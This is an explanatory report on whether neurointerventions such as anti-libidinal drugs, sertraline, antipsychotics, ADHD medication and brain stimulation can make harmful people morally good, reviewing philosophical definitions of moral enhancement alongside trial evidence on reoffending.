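# Can bad people be made good by changing their brains? Brain intervention as a remedy for harmful conduct

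## What would it mean to make a bad person good by changing the brain?

A neurointervention is a procedure that acts physically, chemically or biologically on the brain. Most have ordinary medical purposes, but this report concerns those meant to reduce harmful conduct. The law already uses a few of these, and *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’* (2022), a paper in bioethics, gives two examples. Courts in the United Kingdom can require offenders who misuse drugs to undergo opioid substitution therapy, and some jurisdictions in the United States and Europe can require sexual offenders to take anti-libidinal drugs as part of a sentence or as a condition of release. These drugs, popularly known as "chemical castration", lower sexual drive, often by suppressing testosterone. Other interventions are less established. *The various faces of vulnerability* (2023) mentions SSRIs,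 a common class of antidepressants, as a possible remedy for impulsive aggression, and also brain stimulation, which uses weak currents, magnetic fields or implanted electrodes to change activity in a brain region.

Whether brain interventions could make a bad person good is a broader question than whether they reduce crime, and their history is one reason to keep the two questions separate. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson note in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification* that practitioners once used radical psychosurgery to control aggression and electrical brain implants to "treat" homosexuality. Even if the implants had worked perfectly, they would not have made the people who received them morally better, because homosexuality is not a moral fault.

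### Treatment, enhancement and punishment

Moral enhancement is the use of biomedical means to make someone morally better in motive, judgement or conduct. This wide definition applies however bad the person was to start with, but some philosophers prefer a narrower one. Nicholas Agar reserves "enhancement" for raising people above the human norm. He would describe giving a serial killer such as Ted Bundy a normal sensitivity to suffering as moral therapy, according to *On defining moral enhancement* (Raus, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a survey of rival definitions. Dorothee Horstkötter and her co-authors similarly regard bringing someone up to an average level of moral reflection or behaviour as medical treatment.

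Treatment is hard to separate from enhancement here because nobody has an objective measure of normal moral functioning, whereas doctors can say roughly what normal eyesight is. Raus and colleagues point out that anyone who picks a cut-off has already made a moral decision. The same drug could also bring a callous man up to average and an average man above it, so nobody could tell from the drug alone whether it was a therapy or an enhancement. And "treatment" suggests that the person was ill, which is plausible for some wrongdoers but doubtful for others. Many authors use "enhancement" in the wide sense, which leaves these questions open.

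Whether something is a punishment depends on the intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* defines legal punishment as something intended to be burdensome and condemnatory, imposed on a supposed offender for a supposed crime by a person or body that claims the authority to do so. A parking ticket is also a burden, but the entry classes it as a mere penalty because it need not express condemnation.

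An injection that lowers testosterone may be treatment, punishment or neither, depending on why the state gives it. Forsberg and Douglas (2017), in *Anti-Libidinal Interventions in Sex Offenders*, argue that much of the debate over these drugs rests on the mistaken assumption that their purpose is purely medical. They examine section 645 of the California Penal Code and the mental health regime of England and Wales, and conclude that the state's purpose in giving at least some of these drugs is partly correctional. The purpose affects whether consent is needed, because medical treatment usually requires the patient's valid consent, whereas the natural comparison for a correctional intervention is prison, which doesn't require the prisoner's consent. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, also distinguishes between imposing an intervention solely because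 a person is dangerous, in which case his past crime counts only as evidence of what he may do next, and imposing it partly because he committed the crime.

Most proposals for offenders are described as rehabilitation. Forsberg and Douglas (2020), in *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?*, complain that people often leave this word undefined and use it in widely different ways. The proposals usually aim to change the traits that led to the crime. Tesink (2025), in *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, expects courts to offer such a procedure on top of a prison sentence, in return for a shorter sentence, or as a condition of early release. Prison would remain the punishment, with the drug intended to reform the offender.

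### Five people and three results

People are bad in different ways, and a procedure that helps one person may be useless or harmful for another. Five invented cases will serve as examples.

- The impulsive man attacks people who have only mildly provoked him, and regrets it afterwards. His anger outruns his judgement.
- The man with unwanted urges feels sexual desires that he knows he must not act on, and would be glad to lose them. The fault seems to lie in a desire he never chose, and his values are sound.
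- The callous man harms others when it suits him and feels no remorse. Their suffering carries no weight with him.
- The believer kills for a murderous cause that he sincerely thinks just. He may be brave and unselfish, but he is badly wrong about what is right and about whose lives count.
- The ruler orders killings in order to keep power. He may know quite well that they are wrong, and he puts his own position first.

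Real people fit these descriptions less neatly. The callous man resembles someone with a high score for psychopathy, a measured cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct. Yet *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?* (2015), a paper on remorse, warns that many remorseless offenders may not lack empathy to a pathological degree. The man with unwanted urges may have what *One a Day Keeps the Prison Away* (Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues, 2024) calls problematic sexual arousal, an umbrella term for excessive sexual thinking and behaviour, but many people with strong sexual urges are not troubled by them.

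Someone who claims to have made one of these men good could mean any of three things. The man may now be harmless, in that he no longer does what he did. He may have better motives, because he wants better things or his worst desires no longer control him. Or he may have become a good agent, someone who judges well what he ought to do and does it for the right reasons.

Raus and colleagues describe an imaginary prisoner, Jack, who molested a child and, after a great deal of therapy, still cannot see what was wrong with it. Surgeons sedate him against his will and implant a chip that stops him from doing it again, but he thinks exactly as he did before. Writers who judge moral enhancement by conduct count this as an example. The bioethicist John Harris would call it behaviour control, since he takes moral enhancement to involve a better ability to think ethically. Conversely, a person's moral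 beliefs may improve while he goes on behaving as badly as ever.

Better motives do not guarantee good judgement. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, show this with empathy, the capacity that proposals for moral enhancement most often aim to increase. Counsellors who cannot distance themselves from their clients' grief may become exhausted and do their work less well. Donors may respond more strongly to one named victim than to a larger group of anonymous people whom the same gift would help more. Earp and colleagues therefore define moral neuroenhancement by whether the person becomes a morally better agent, and they think that boosting any single capacity is at best a small part of achieving this. A better agent needs something like the ability to recognise when empathy ought to guide him, and to feel it or hold it back accordingly.

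The five men need very different things. The impulsive man perhaps needs least. If he already cares about the people he hits and knows that he should not hit them, a drug that damped his anger might achieve all three results, because only his anger kept him from acting on his judgement. Something similar holds for the man with unwanted urges. Savulescu and colleagues call hormonal treatment of sexual offenders a "crude" form of moral enhancement, and the description seems fair for a man who already hates his urges. The same drug would probably only make Jack harmless. Heavy sedation, for instance, might make the callous man harmless too, but to become good he would have to start caring about other people.

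The believer is a harder case, because some of the usual remedies would make him more dangerous. Savulescu and colleagues discuss Heinrich Himmler, who reportedly told his masseur that the killing he thought necessary would be a great burden for him to bear. Himmler saw himself as making a sacrifice for future generations of Germans. More willingness to sacrifice himself would not have improved him, since he held that the interests of Jews had no weight. *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) quotes Persson and Savulescu's definition, on which a moral enhancer must strengthen the disposition to try to do what you think you morally ought to do. The believer is a problem for this definition, because he already has that disposition strongly and needs different beliefs about what he ought to do.

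Savulescu and colleagues observe that even an undemanding morality requires people to refrain from killing those who stand in the way of their advancement. The ruler will not give up advancement to meet that requirement. A greater willingness to give up his own advantage is close to what he lacks, though it would do no good in the believer's case.

### How the modern debate began

The modern debate dates from *Moral Enhancement*, a paper by the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008). Douglas set out to refute the view, which he called the Bioconservative Thesis, that biomedical enhancement would be morally impermissible even if it worked and the law allowed it. Defenders of that view often argued that enhancement benefits the enhanced person but harms others, as when someone makes herself cleverer and takes a job another person would have had. Douglas proposed improving people's motives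 as an enhancement that escapes this argument, because others tend to benefit when a person's motives improve.

Douglas defines moral enhancement in terms of motives. A person morally enhances herself when she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her better future motives, taken as a whole, than she would otherwise have had. By motives he means the mental or neural states and processes that lead a person to act if no contrary motive intervenes. One motive can get worse as long as the full set improves, and a well-founded attempt counts even if it later fails. The definition does not require a drug, so self-education can qualify. Douglas explicitly does not claim that the enhanced person is more moral, has a better character or will necessarily act better.

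Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some favour correct moral reasoning and others favour sympathy. Douglas avoided this problem by focusing on what he called counter-moral emotions, which on any plausible view are either bad motives themselves or interfere with good ones. His examples were a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. Either can impair a person's reasoning and suppress sympathy. He allowed that aggression is sometimes called for, as when a bystander sees one person attack another in the street. He therefore claimed only that weakening some emotions would, in some circumstances, leave a person with better motives.

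The case Douglas defended was also modest. A man called Smith has some bad motives and can take a pill, or undergo some similar procedure, that weakens the emotions responsible and has no side effects. He is free to refuse, and if he accepts, he does so for the best possible reasons. Douglas concluded that Smith would probably do nothing wrong by accepting. This 2008 argument does not cover a prisoner whose release depends on the injection.

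In the same year, and independently of Smith's case, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the bolder claim that humans urgently need moral enhancement because their power to destroy themselves is growing. Harris later objected that Douglas's proposal to change emotions directly would take away too much freedom. Douglas (2011) tried to answer this objection in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*.

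A separate literature concerns offenders. Douglas (2014) suggested that the state could sometimes use medical interventions in response to crime without valid consent. Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, reconstructs this as an argument from parity: states already imprison people without their consent, so anyone who accepts prison needs a reason to reject medical intervention without consent. *Treatment for Crime* (2018), a collection of essays edited by Birks and Douglas, starts from the failings of prison, which damages health and relationships and does little to prevent reoffending. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* (2022) finds two assumptions throughout this discussion: that there are practical reasons to use these interventions, such as protecting the public, and that whether they are permissible depends on whether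 they unjustifiably infringe offenders' rights.

Barn also objected that Douglas, in writing of an offender who would emerge "a morally better person", had conflated crime with moral badness and cast criminals in general as morally deficient. Douglas addresses the objection in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity* (2016). Whatever he intended, crime and moral badness are different. A person can break an unjust law and be admirable for it. The believer may be following his government's orders, and the ruler may have written the law himself, so a literature about convicted offenders could overlook the two men who do the most killing.

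### Three separate questions

Writers on this subject often confuse three questions that call for different kinds of answer. The first is whether a procedure changes conduct or motives, in whom, by how much and with what side effects. Evidence can answer this. The second is whether the change would make the person good. That depends on what goodness is, and no clinical trial can settle it. The third is whether anyone may carry out the procedure, which is a matter of rights, consent and authority.

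Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. As Raus and colleagues note, Harris can consistently say that Jack's implant is not a moral enhancement and that such an implant might sometimes be justified. Conversely, a forced operation might make the callous man truly care about others and still wrong him. Earp and colleagues make the related point about research that there could be a duty to develop a technology even if it would then be wrong to use it.

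Definitions of moral enhancement can obscure what an intervention does and whether it is justified. Harris and the philosopher John Shook count something as a moral enhancement only if it has the desired effect. This usage excludes every failure, and every case that leaves the person worse, so the risks seem to disappear. Raus and colleagues also worry that labelling the castration of offenders as moral enhancement may make it look more acceptable. If a trial finds that fewer men reoffend while taking a drug, that is evidence of the drug's effect on reoffending. It leaves open whether the men have become better people and whether a court was entitled to give them the drug.

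## Which brain interventions reduce harmful conduct, and by how much?

Disease can change a person's conduct by changing the brain. Burns and Swerdlow published the best-known case in 2003, and *From Neuroscience to Law* gives the details. A 40-year-old man with no record of sexual interest in children became absorbed in pornography, some of it showing children, and began making sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. He later went into hospital with a headache, told staff he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and propositioned the nurses. He had poor balance and seemed unconcerned that he had wet himself. A scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye socket.

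Surgeons removed the tumour and he regained control of his body. He then completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and went home, since he no longer seemed a threat to his stepdaughter. A year later he had another persistent headache and was secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back. His symptoms later subsided again.

This is better evidence than most single cases because the conduct came and went with the tumour. It is less clear whether the tumour gave him a new desire or weakened his control over one he had always kept to himself. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* raises the second possibility. In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) reviewed 64 cases in which people first behaved this way after brain damage, and argues that they look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a new sexual interest in children. The incidents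 with the landlady and the nurses fit that reading.

If Joyal is right, the operation restored the restraint the man had shown for most of his life. That is encouraging for the few offenders who have a tumour, but we can learn little from it about a man whose brain looks normal and who never had such restraint.

### What lesions show

The damaged areas, or lesions, in such patients are not all in one place. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* collected 19 cases, with damage ranging from the right frontal lobe to the brainstem. Darby and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for a shared network. They mapped the lesions in 17 published cases of people who had turned to crime after a brain injury. They then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions are normally active in step with each damaged spot, a design summarised in *Functional and structural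 lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders*. Two lesions in different places can belong to the same network if both spots are normally active in step with the same third region.

*The origins of evil* re-analysed the 17 lesions studied by Darby and colleagues. It reports that Darby's team found that the network mainly overlapped with structures involved in moral decision-making. The re-analysis used scans of people carrying out tasks, whereas Darby's volunteers were at rest, and its maps for the different lesions overlapped only weakly, by 29.4% at most. So the finding of one common network may depend partly on the method.

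A larger study of patients who became aggressive after a brain injury, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026), points to a similar region. Of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour, 25 fell into one group, whose lesions centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. But another 22 patients in that group had no reported criminal behaviour, so damage to this network evidently does not make everyone a criminal. The proportion of people with such damage who commit crimes may be much lower than 25 in 47, because those who remained peaceful would not have been included in a study of aggression.

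Even a perfect map of this kind would only show where damage makes people worse. It wouldn't establish that drugs, electrical stimulation or surgery at the same place in an undamaged brain would make anyone better.

### Surgery on people without a tumour

The psychosurgeons who once operated to control aggression were not removing a disease that had appeared along with the violence. A follow-up that compares such patients only with their earlier selves can show that they became calmer, but not that the operation was the cause. Doctors tend to operate when patients are at their worst, and such patients often improve somewhat even without treatment. The patients also received a lot of care and attention, and the people judging the results had usually hoped for improvement.

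A patient may stop hitting people because he is less angry or because he has lost the initiative to do much at all. The count of assaults would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a follow-up would have to record what else he stopped doing.

Deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, is easier to study because doctors can switch the current on and off without telling the patient. Tesink lists it among the techniques that might reduce aggressive tendencies. She also cites reports that some Parkinson's patients treated with it became apathetic or hypersexual, and others more impulsive and self-centred, which are worrying side effects for a treatment meant for violent offenders.

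### Comparing a patient with himself

Far more evidence exists for drugs, and the largest studies come from Sweden, where researchers can link national records of prescriptions, diagnoses and convictions. Comparing patients who take a drug with patients who don't could mislead, because people who reliably collect their prescriptions probably differ from those who don't in other ways that affect crime.

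Fazel, Zetterqvist and colleagues (2014), in *Antipsychotics, mood stabilisers, and risk of violent crime*, dealt with this by comparing each patient's time on medication with his own time off it. They followed 82,647 people who had been prescribed an antipsychotic or a mood stabiliser between 2006 and 2009. They counted two or more prescriptions no more than four months apart as a period on medication, and a longer gap as a period off it. In the statistical model, each patient has his own baseline rate of violent crime, which is multiplied by a factor called the hazard ratio while he is on the drug. Each patient's periods are compared only with each other, so the baseline cancels out, along with everything about him that stayed the same over the four years, such as his genes and childhood.

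The rate of violent crime was 45% lower when patients were on antipsychotics than when they were off them (hazard ratio 0.55; 95% confidence interval for the reduction, 36% to 53%). It was 24% lower on mood stabilisers, but only in patients with bipolar disorder. For all these drugs taken together, the rate was 64% lower on medication when Fazel and colleagues compared different people with one another, but 43% lower when they compared each person's time on medication with the same person's time off it. Some of the apparent benefit in the first comparison probably came from other differences between people who take their medicine and people who don't.

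This design cannot remove influences that change over time. Suppose a man loses his flat, starts drinking, stops collecting his prescriptions and then assaults someone. His record would show a crime during a period off medication, even if the drug had never made him less violent. Fazel and colleagues made several checks. The association was about as strong in patients who started a drug after a period without it as in those who stopped, and men abandoning treatment before a crime would not easily explain the lower rate after starting. If regular contact with a clinic explained the association, violent crime should also have been lower when the same patients were taking SSRIs, but it was not. Long-acting injections, which patients certainly receive because staff administer them, were associated with a 40% lower rate. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove causation,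 but I think most readers would conclude that antipsychotics prevent some violence in people who need them.

About 40% of these people had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychosis. Fewer than 1% had a recorded diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, the nearest category to the callous man. Over the four years, courts convicted only 6.5% of the men and 1.4% of the women of a violent crime.

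The same method produced the best-known result on medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition that involves inattention and impulsiveness. *Medication for Attention Deficit-Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (Lichtenstein, Halldner and colleagues, 2012) covers 25,656 people with ADHD. During medicated periods, the rate of criminal convictions was 32% lower for men and 41% lower for women, as HealthDay's *For Patients With ADHD, Lower Criminality Rates With Med Use* reports.

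*ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries* (2025), a newer Swedish study, found a smaller effect. It is an observational study designed to imitate a trial. Among 148,581 people with a new diagnosis, it compared those who started medication within three months with those who didn't, weighting the groups to make them more alike. Over two years, the rate of first crimes was 65.1 per 1,000 person-years among those who started and 76.1 among those who didn't, a reduction of 13% after adjustment. The two estimates needn't conflict, because the earlier one concerns what happens while people are medicated and the newer one concerns the decision to start, after which some people may soon stop. A court or doctor considering whether to offer the drug has more reason to care about the newer estimate.

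Nearly all of this evidence concerns people with ADHD in general, few of whom are in prison. *A Remedy for Crime?* (2024), a systematic review of ADHD drugs for prisoners, covers five studies. Only one of them, which followed 25 people, reported on reoffending.

### Drugs that lower testosterone

Courts already use anti-libidinal drugs, but the evidence for them is thin. Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, describe the evidence for interventions to prevent child sexual abuse as limited, citing systematic reviews from Cochrane in 2015 and the *BMJ* in 2013. They also note that nobody had carried out randomised trials of the hormone drugs in standard use, which raise testosterone before suppressing it. Many studies measure something other than offending. Among the leuprolide studies in *Pharmacological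 Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, a 2024 review, some recorded sexual desire and hormone levels, and others looked at how one patient's brain responded to erotic pictures.

Landgren and colleagues tested a newer drug, degarelix, which doctors use against prostate cancer and which cuts testosterone to castration levels within three days. They recruited 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had come forward through a Swedish telephone helpline for unwanted sexuality. Half received an injection of degarelix and half a placebo, and neither the men nor the assessors knew who had received which. Five of the men reported a previous conviction for a sexual offence involving contact.

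Since few of the men were likely to offend within weeks, the researchers built a risk score from 0 to 15 that gave equal weight to five things: paedophilic disorder, sexual preoccupation, poor self-regulation, low empathy, and the man's own estimate of what he would do if he could easily avoid being caught. Two weeks after the injection, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 in the degarelix group and from 7.8 to 6.6 in the placebo group. The 1.8-point difference between these reductions was statistically significant, but the researchers had decided beforehand that only a reduction of 5 points would be clinically significant. Degarelix produced a reduction that large only among the men at highest risk, and each group had three of them.

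The components of the score are more informative than the total. Sexual preoccupation fell, as did the score for paedophilic disorder, and at ten weeks 15 of the 26 men given degarelix denied any sexual attraction to minors, compared with 3 of the 26 on placebo. Empathy and self-regulation did not improve relative to placebo. The drug reduced the men's desire but left them otherwise roughly the same, as one would expect from the way it works. Perhaps that was all some of them wanted. At ten weeks, 15 of the men on degarelix said they would like another injection.

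Almost nine in ten men in the degarelix group reported physical side effects, and 11 had raised liver enzymes. Two went into hospital because of increased suicidal thoughts, although one had reported such thoughts before the injection. The groups didn't differ significantly in suicidality overall. Ten weeks is too short to show the effects of prolonged hormone deficiency, and one patient in the leuprolide literature developed osteoporosis.

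Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many offences, if any, the lower scores prevented. It would also be hard to find out by counting convictions in a trial, because authorities prosecute only about 1% of people who sexually abuse children, according to the estimate they cite.

### The sertraline trial

The best single experiment in this field studied impulsive men. For decades, researchers had found low levels of a by-product of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, in impulsive and aggressive people. SSRIs act on serotonin, so they might reduce impulsive violence. In a small pilot study of the SSRI sertraline, men were less impulsive, less angry and less assaultive after three months, but they all knew they were taking the drug.

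In *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) tested sertraline on 630 men in New South Wales. Each had at least two convictions for violence and a high score on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire. All of them took sertraline for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 319 to continue and 311 to switch to an identical placebo. Neither the men nor the nurses knew who was taking which. The main outcome was a conviction for a violent offence committed in the next 12 months. The researchers took convictions from the state's database, so they could check even men who had dropped out.

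In the sertraline group, 22.6% of the men committed such an offence, compared with 22.5% in the placebo group (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.34).

About five months into the trial, impulsiveness scores had dropped by nearly 18 points among the men on sertraline who were still answering questionnaires, and by nearly 19 points among the men on placebo. Anger and irritability also fell by similar amounts in both groups. In a before-and-after study, such improvements would be credited to the treatment, which is a reason to distrust uncontrolled reports about surgery as well as pills.

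Butler and colleagues had planned for 3.8% of participants to give up sertraline or switch, but by 12 months only about a quarter of the men were still taking their tablets on most days. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of offering sertraline to such men than about its effect in men who take it every day. But even among the men who took more of their tablets, violent offending did not differ significantly between sertraline and placebo.

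Domestic violence is the only outcome on which the drug might have helped. Over 24 months, 28.2% of the sertraline group and 35.7% of the placebo group committed a domestic violence offence, a category that includes breaches of protective orders and damage to property as well as assaults. Butler and colleagues suggest that domestic violence may involve more emotional reactivity than other violence, which sertraline could plausibly dampen. But they hadn't planned the 24-month analysis, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect. At 12 months, when they had planned to compare the groups, the difference was not statistically significant. I think this is a good reason to run another trial, but not to prescribe the drug to violent husbands in the meantime.

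Men in both groups also received weekly phone calls from nurses, saw psychiatrists and psychologists, and had help with housing, welfare and the courts. This support may have prevented some violence by itself. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the placebo group with men who had started the four-week run-in but never reached the randomised stage. After adjusting for differences in background, it estimated that the placebo participants committed an average of 0.19 fewer violent offences each over 12 months. That suggests the support may have reduced violence more than the drug did, but the men were not randomly assigned to these two groups. Many of the comparison men had lost contact or lost interest. Men who keep their appointments may be less violent anyway, and the analysis could adjust only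 for differences that had been measured.

### Weak currents

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through the scalp to make a region of the brain more or less active. The usual target is the prefrontal cortex, which helps people restrain themselves. The method is cheap and painless enough to test against a sham version.

Tesink cites two research groups that reported less aggression after tDCS in forensic settings. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation targeting the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces reactive aggression* (2022), Sergiou and colleagues studied aggression in response to provocation. They used high-definition tDCS, which directs the current more narrowly, and targeted this region because earlier work had linked it to violence in forensic patients who misuse cocaine and alcohol. In *Stimulating the criminal brain* (2020), Hofhansel, Regenbogen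 and colleagues found that prefrontal stimulation affected criminal offenders and controls differently.

Other experiments with offenders have measured outcomes less directly related to violence. In *The effect of HD-tDCS on brain oscillations*, 50 violent forensic patients with substance dependence received real or sham stimulation for 20 minutes twice a day over five days. Stimulation had no effect on the strength of their brain rhythms, but some frontal regions became more synchronised. In *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders* (2024), 22 violent offenders and 24 other men played a game in which each press of a button inflates a balloon and earns money, until the balloon bursts. Stimulation improved the offenders' decisions but made no difference to the other men's.

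The literature as a whole is less promising. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* (2023) reviewed randomised studies and found that nine of the 13 using ordinary tDCS reported a significant fall in aggression, while two reported a significant rise. Only one study in the review involved forensic participants. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and small studies that find nothing may never be published.

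Denson, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, combined 93 results from 25 sham-controlled experiments on anger and aggression. They had predicted a reduction, but the average effect was close to zero, at −0.03 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.30 to 0.24). Separate analyses of three prefrontal regions found no effect either. They caution that the original experiments had low statistical power. An average can also hide a benefit to a minority, and the balloon experiment gives some reason to think that offenders might respond where other people don't. A trial in offenders would have to show such a benefit before anyone could justifiably claim it.

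Laboratory tests of aggression would not be enough for such a trial. They typically let a volunteer punish an opponent who has provoked him, for instance with a burst of noise. This is a reasonable way to study anger, but the volunteer is safe, sober and aware that someone is watching. A man who chooses a quieter noise in the laboratory may still attack somebody outside a pub on a Saturday night. Questionnaires depend on honesty and insight, which a violent man who wants an early release may lack. Convictions reflect real harm but miss most of it. A good trial would therefore combine convictions with reports from the people who live with each participant, and would continue for a year or more after the last session of stimulation.

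### How many people must be treated to prevent one from reoffending?

A 30% relative reduction in reoffending can be large or small in absolute terms, depending on how many people would have reoffended without treatment. The useful figure is the number of people who must be treated for one fewer to reoffend, which is 1 divided by the product of the reoffending rate without treatment and the relative reduction.

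Suppose a drug reduces reoffending by 30% both in people convicted of sexual offences and in people convicted of theft (all figures here are hypothetical). Without treatment, 11.7% of those convicted of sexual offences would commit another. The drug lowers this by 3.51 percentage points, so doctors must treat about 29 people to prevent one from reoffending. Of those convicted of theft, 53.9% would reoffend without treatment. The drug lowers this by 16.17 points, so doctors need to treat only about 6 people to prevent one from reoffending.

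Of the 29 in the first group, roughly 26 would not have reoffended anyway, and 2 would reoffend despite the drug. All 29 would bear its side effects. Of the 6 thieves, about 3 would not have reoffended anyway. A sexual offence usually does far more harm than a theft, so treating 29 people may still be worthwhile, but any defence of it has to include the burden on the 26. The example also assumes that the drug reduces reoffending by the same percentage in both groups, which might not be true of a real drug.

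The newer Swedish estimate for ADHD medication is 11 fewer first crimes per 1,000 person-years. If the drug is the cause, about 91 people would have to start medication and be followed for a year to prevent one first crime. That is acceptable for a medicine people already take for their own benefit, but it would be a weak case for giving it to them solely to protect others. In the sertraline trial, 22.5% of the placebo group reoffended violently, so a 30% reduction would have meant treating about 15 men to prevent one from doing so. But the largest reduction within the trial's confidence interval was 25% among men offered the drug.

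### Which of the five people has a tested remedy?

The man with unwanted urges is best served. The volunteers in the degarelix trial were much like him in that they disliked their desires and asked for help. A doctor could honestly tell him that the drug will probably weaken those desires, that it may make him ill, and that nobody has shown how much it will reduce his chance of offending.

If the impulsive man has ADHD or a psychosis, ordinary treatment for the condition may well make him less likely to commit a crime. If he is simply quick to anger, he resembles the men in the sertraline trial, which excluded people with major mental illness. Sertraline seemed the drug most likely to help such men, but it made no overall difference to their risk of violence.

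Callous people have been studied much less. None of the drug trials described here selected people for callousness, and degarelix did not improve empathy even in men who wanted to change. The closest evidence is an experiment that *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders* mentions. Among people with psychopathic traits, stimulation improved inhibitory control more in those with higher psychopathy scores. But inhibitory control is the ability to hold back, and callous people may already do that well when it suits them.

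No one has tested any intervention on the believer or the ruler. Researchers find participants through clinics, courts and probation offices, and a man who kills on behalf of his government is unlikely to pass through any of them. Success would also be hard to measure, because reconviction rates don't count legal killings and are even less reliable for a ruler who appoints the judges.

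## Would the changed person be good, or only harmless?

Suppose a drug stopped everyone who took it from ever attacking anyone again. Whether these people had become good would depend on what had been wrong with them. Some people do wrong because they have false beliefs about what is right. Others want the wrong things or feel too little for other people, and some know what they should do but cannot make themselves do it. A drug that cured one of these faults might leave the others untouched.

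Savulescu and colleagues hold that a person acts morally when he does the right thing for the right reasons. Few philosophers would object to that, but they disagree about where the right reasons come from. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Agar's warning that if people cannot agree which mental processes morality depends on, they may be unable to agree that a drug has improved anyone's morality.

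### False belief, bad desire and weak will

The believer is the clearest case of someone who is bad because of false beliefs. The callous man's fault seems to lie in his desires and feelings, since he may know exactly what his victims are going through. The impulsive man lacks self-control. The problem for the man with unwanted urges could be either desire or self-control, since he would be safe if he lost the desire or could reliably resist it.

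Shaw, in *Counterproductive criminal rehabilitation*, divides offenders into five hypothetical types along roughly the same lines. Ideological offenders, such as terrorists, act on misguided moral norms. Impaired or inexperienced reasoners have trouble working out what they ought to do, perhaps because nobody taught them. Amoral offenders rarely care about moral norms. Weak-willed offenders want to obey moral norms but fail, sometimes because of addiction. Negligent offenders recognise moral considerations but give them too little thought or weight. They are hard to place because giving something too little weight could be a mistake about its importance, a lack of concern or a lapse of attention.

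### Does knowing what is right make someone want to do it?

Suppose a teacher convinced the callous man that hurting people is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether he would then have any wish to stop. Motivational internalists think he would, because they hold that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something is thereby moved, at least a little, to do it. If such a judgement is a belief, correcting the man's beliefs could give him a better motive without any separate change to his feelings. Most internalists accept that anger or addiction could still overpower that motive.

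The opposing view, which comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is that a belief moves a person only in combination with something he wants. A thirsty man who believes there is water in the next room will get up, but someone who doesn't want water won't. Similarly, the belief that an act is wrong would stop only someone who cared about the victim or wanted to avoid doing wrong. Correcting a person's beliefs would therefore never be enough unless he also had one of these motives.

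The callous man may reply that he knows perfectly well that hurting people is wrong and doesn't care. A Humean can take him at his word, but an internalist has to say that he doesn't really think it wrong, and means only that other people call it wrong. The remedy depends on who is right, because the internalist thinks the man still has something to learn, while the Humean thinks no lesson will help until he cares about something new. A third, mixed position holds that a moral judgement is itself partly a desire or feeling. Someone who holds it can agree that sincere moral judgements always motivate, but will doubt that the callous man could reach one by learning facts alone.

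This dispute matters much less for the believer, because he already wants to do what is right, so correcting his beliefs could be enough on either view. If he came to believe that his victims' lives counted as much as his own, even a Humean would expect his desire to do right to make him stop killing.

The table shows what someone who held each account of badness would try to change in the five men.

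| Person | If the fault is in his beliefs | If it is in his desires or feelings | If it is in his self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive man | Little to correct, unless he often mistakes a slight for a threat | Weaken his anger | Strengthen his restraint |
| Man with unwanted urges | Nothing to correct | Weaken the urges | Help him resist them and avoid temptation |
| Callous man | Convince him that other people's suffering is a reason to stop | Make him care about other people | Nothing useful, if he already restrains himself when it suits him |
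| Believer | Correct his view of what is right and whose lives count | Extend his sympathy to his victims | Nothing useful, and more control could make him deadlier |
| Ruler | Little to correct, if he knows the killings are wrong | Weaken his love of power and make him care about his victims | Helpful only if he already wants to stop |

No single account suits all five men, so it seems more sensible to treat the accounts as diagnoses of different people than as rival theories that each apply to everyone.

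### Can a drug remove a prejudice?

Douglas proposed weakening emotions that get in the way of good motives, including racial aversion. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objected that prejudice is unlikely to be a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. It probably rests on false beliefs about a group, or on a failure to see what is wrong with generalising recklessly from a few cases. The obvious remedy is therefore reasoning and education, perhaps helped by drugs that improve thinking in general. Harris believes that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism over the last hundred years.

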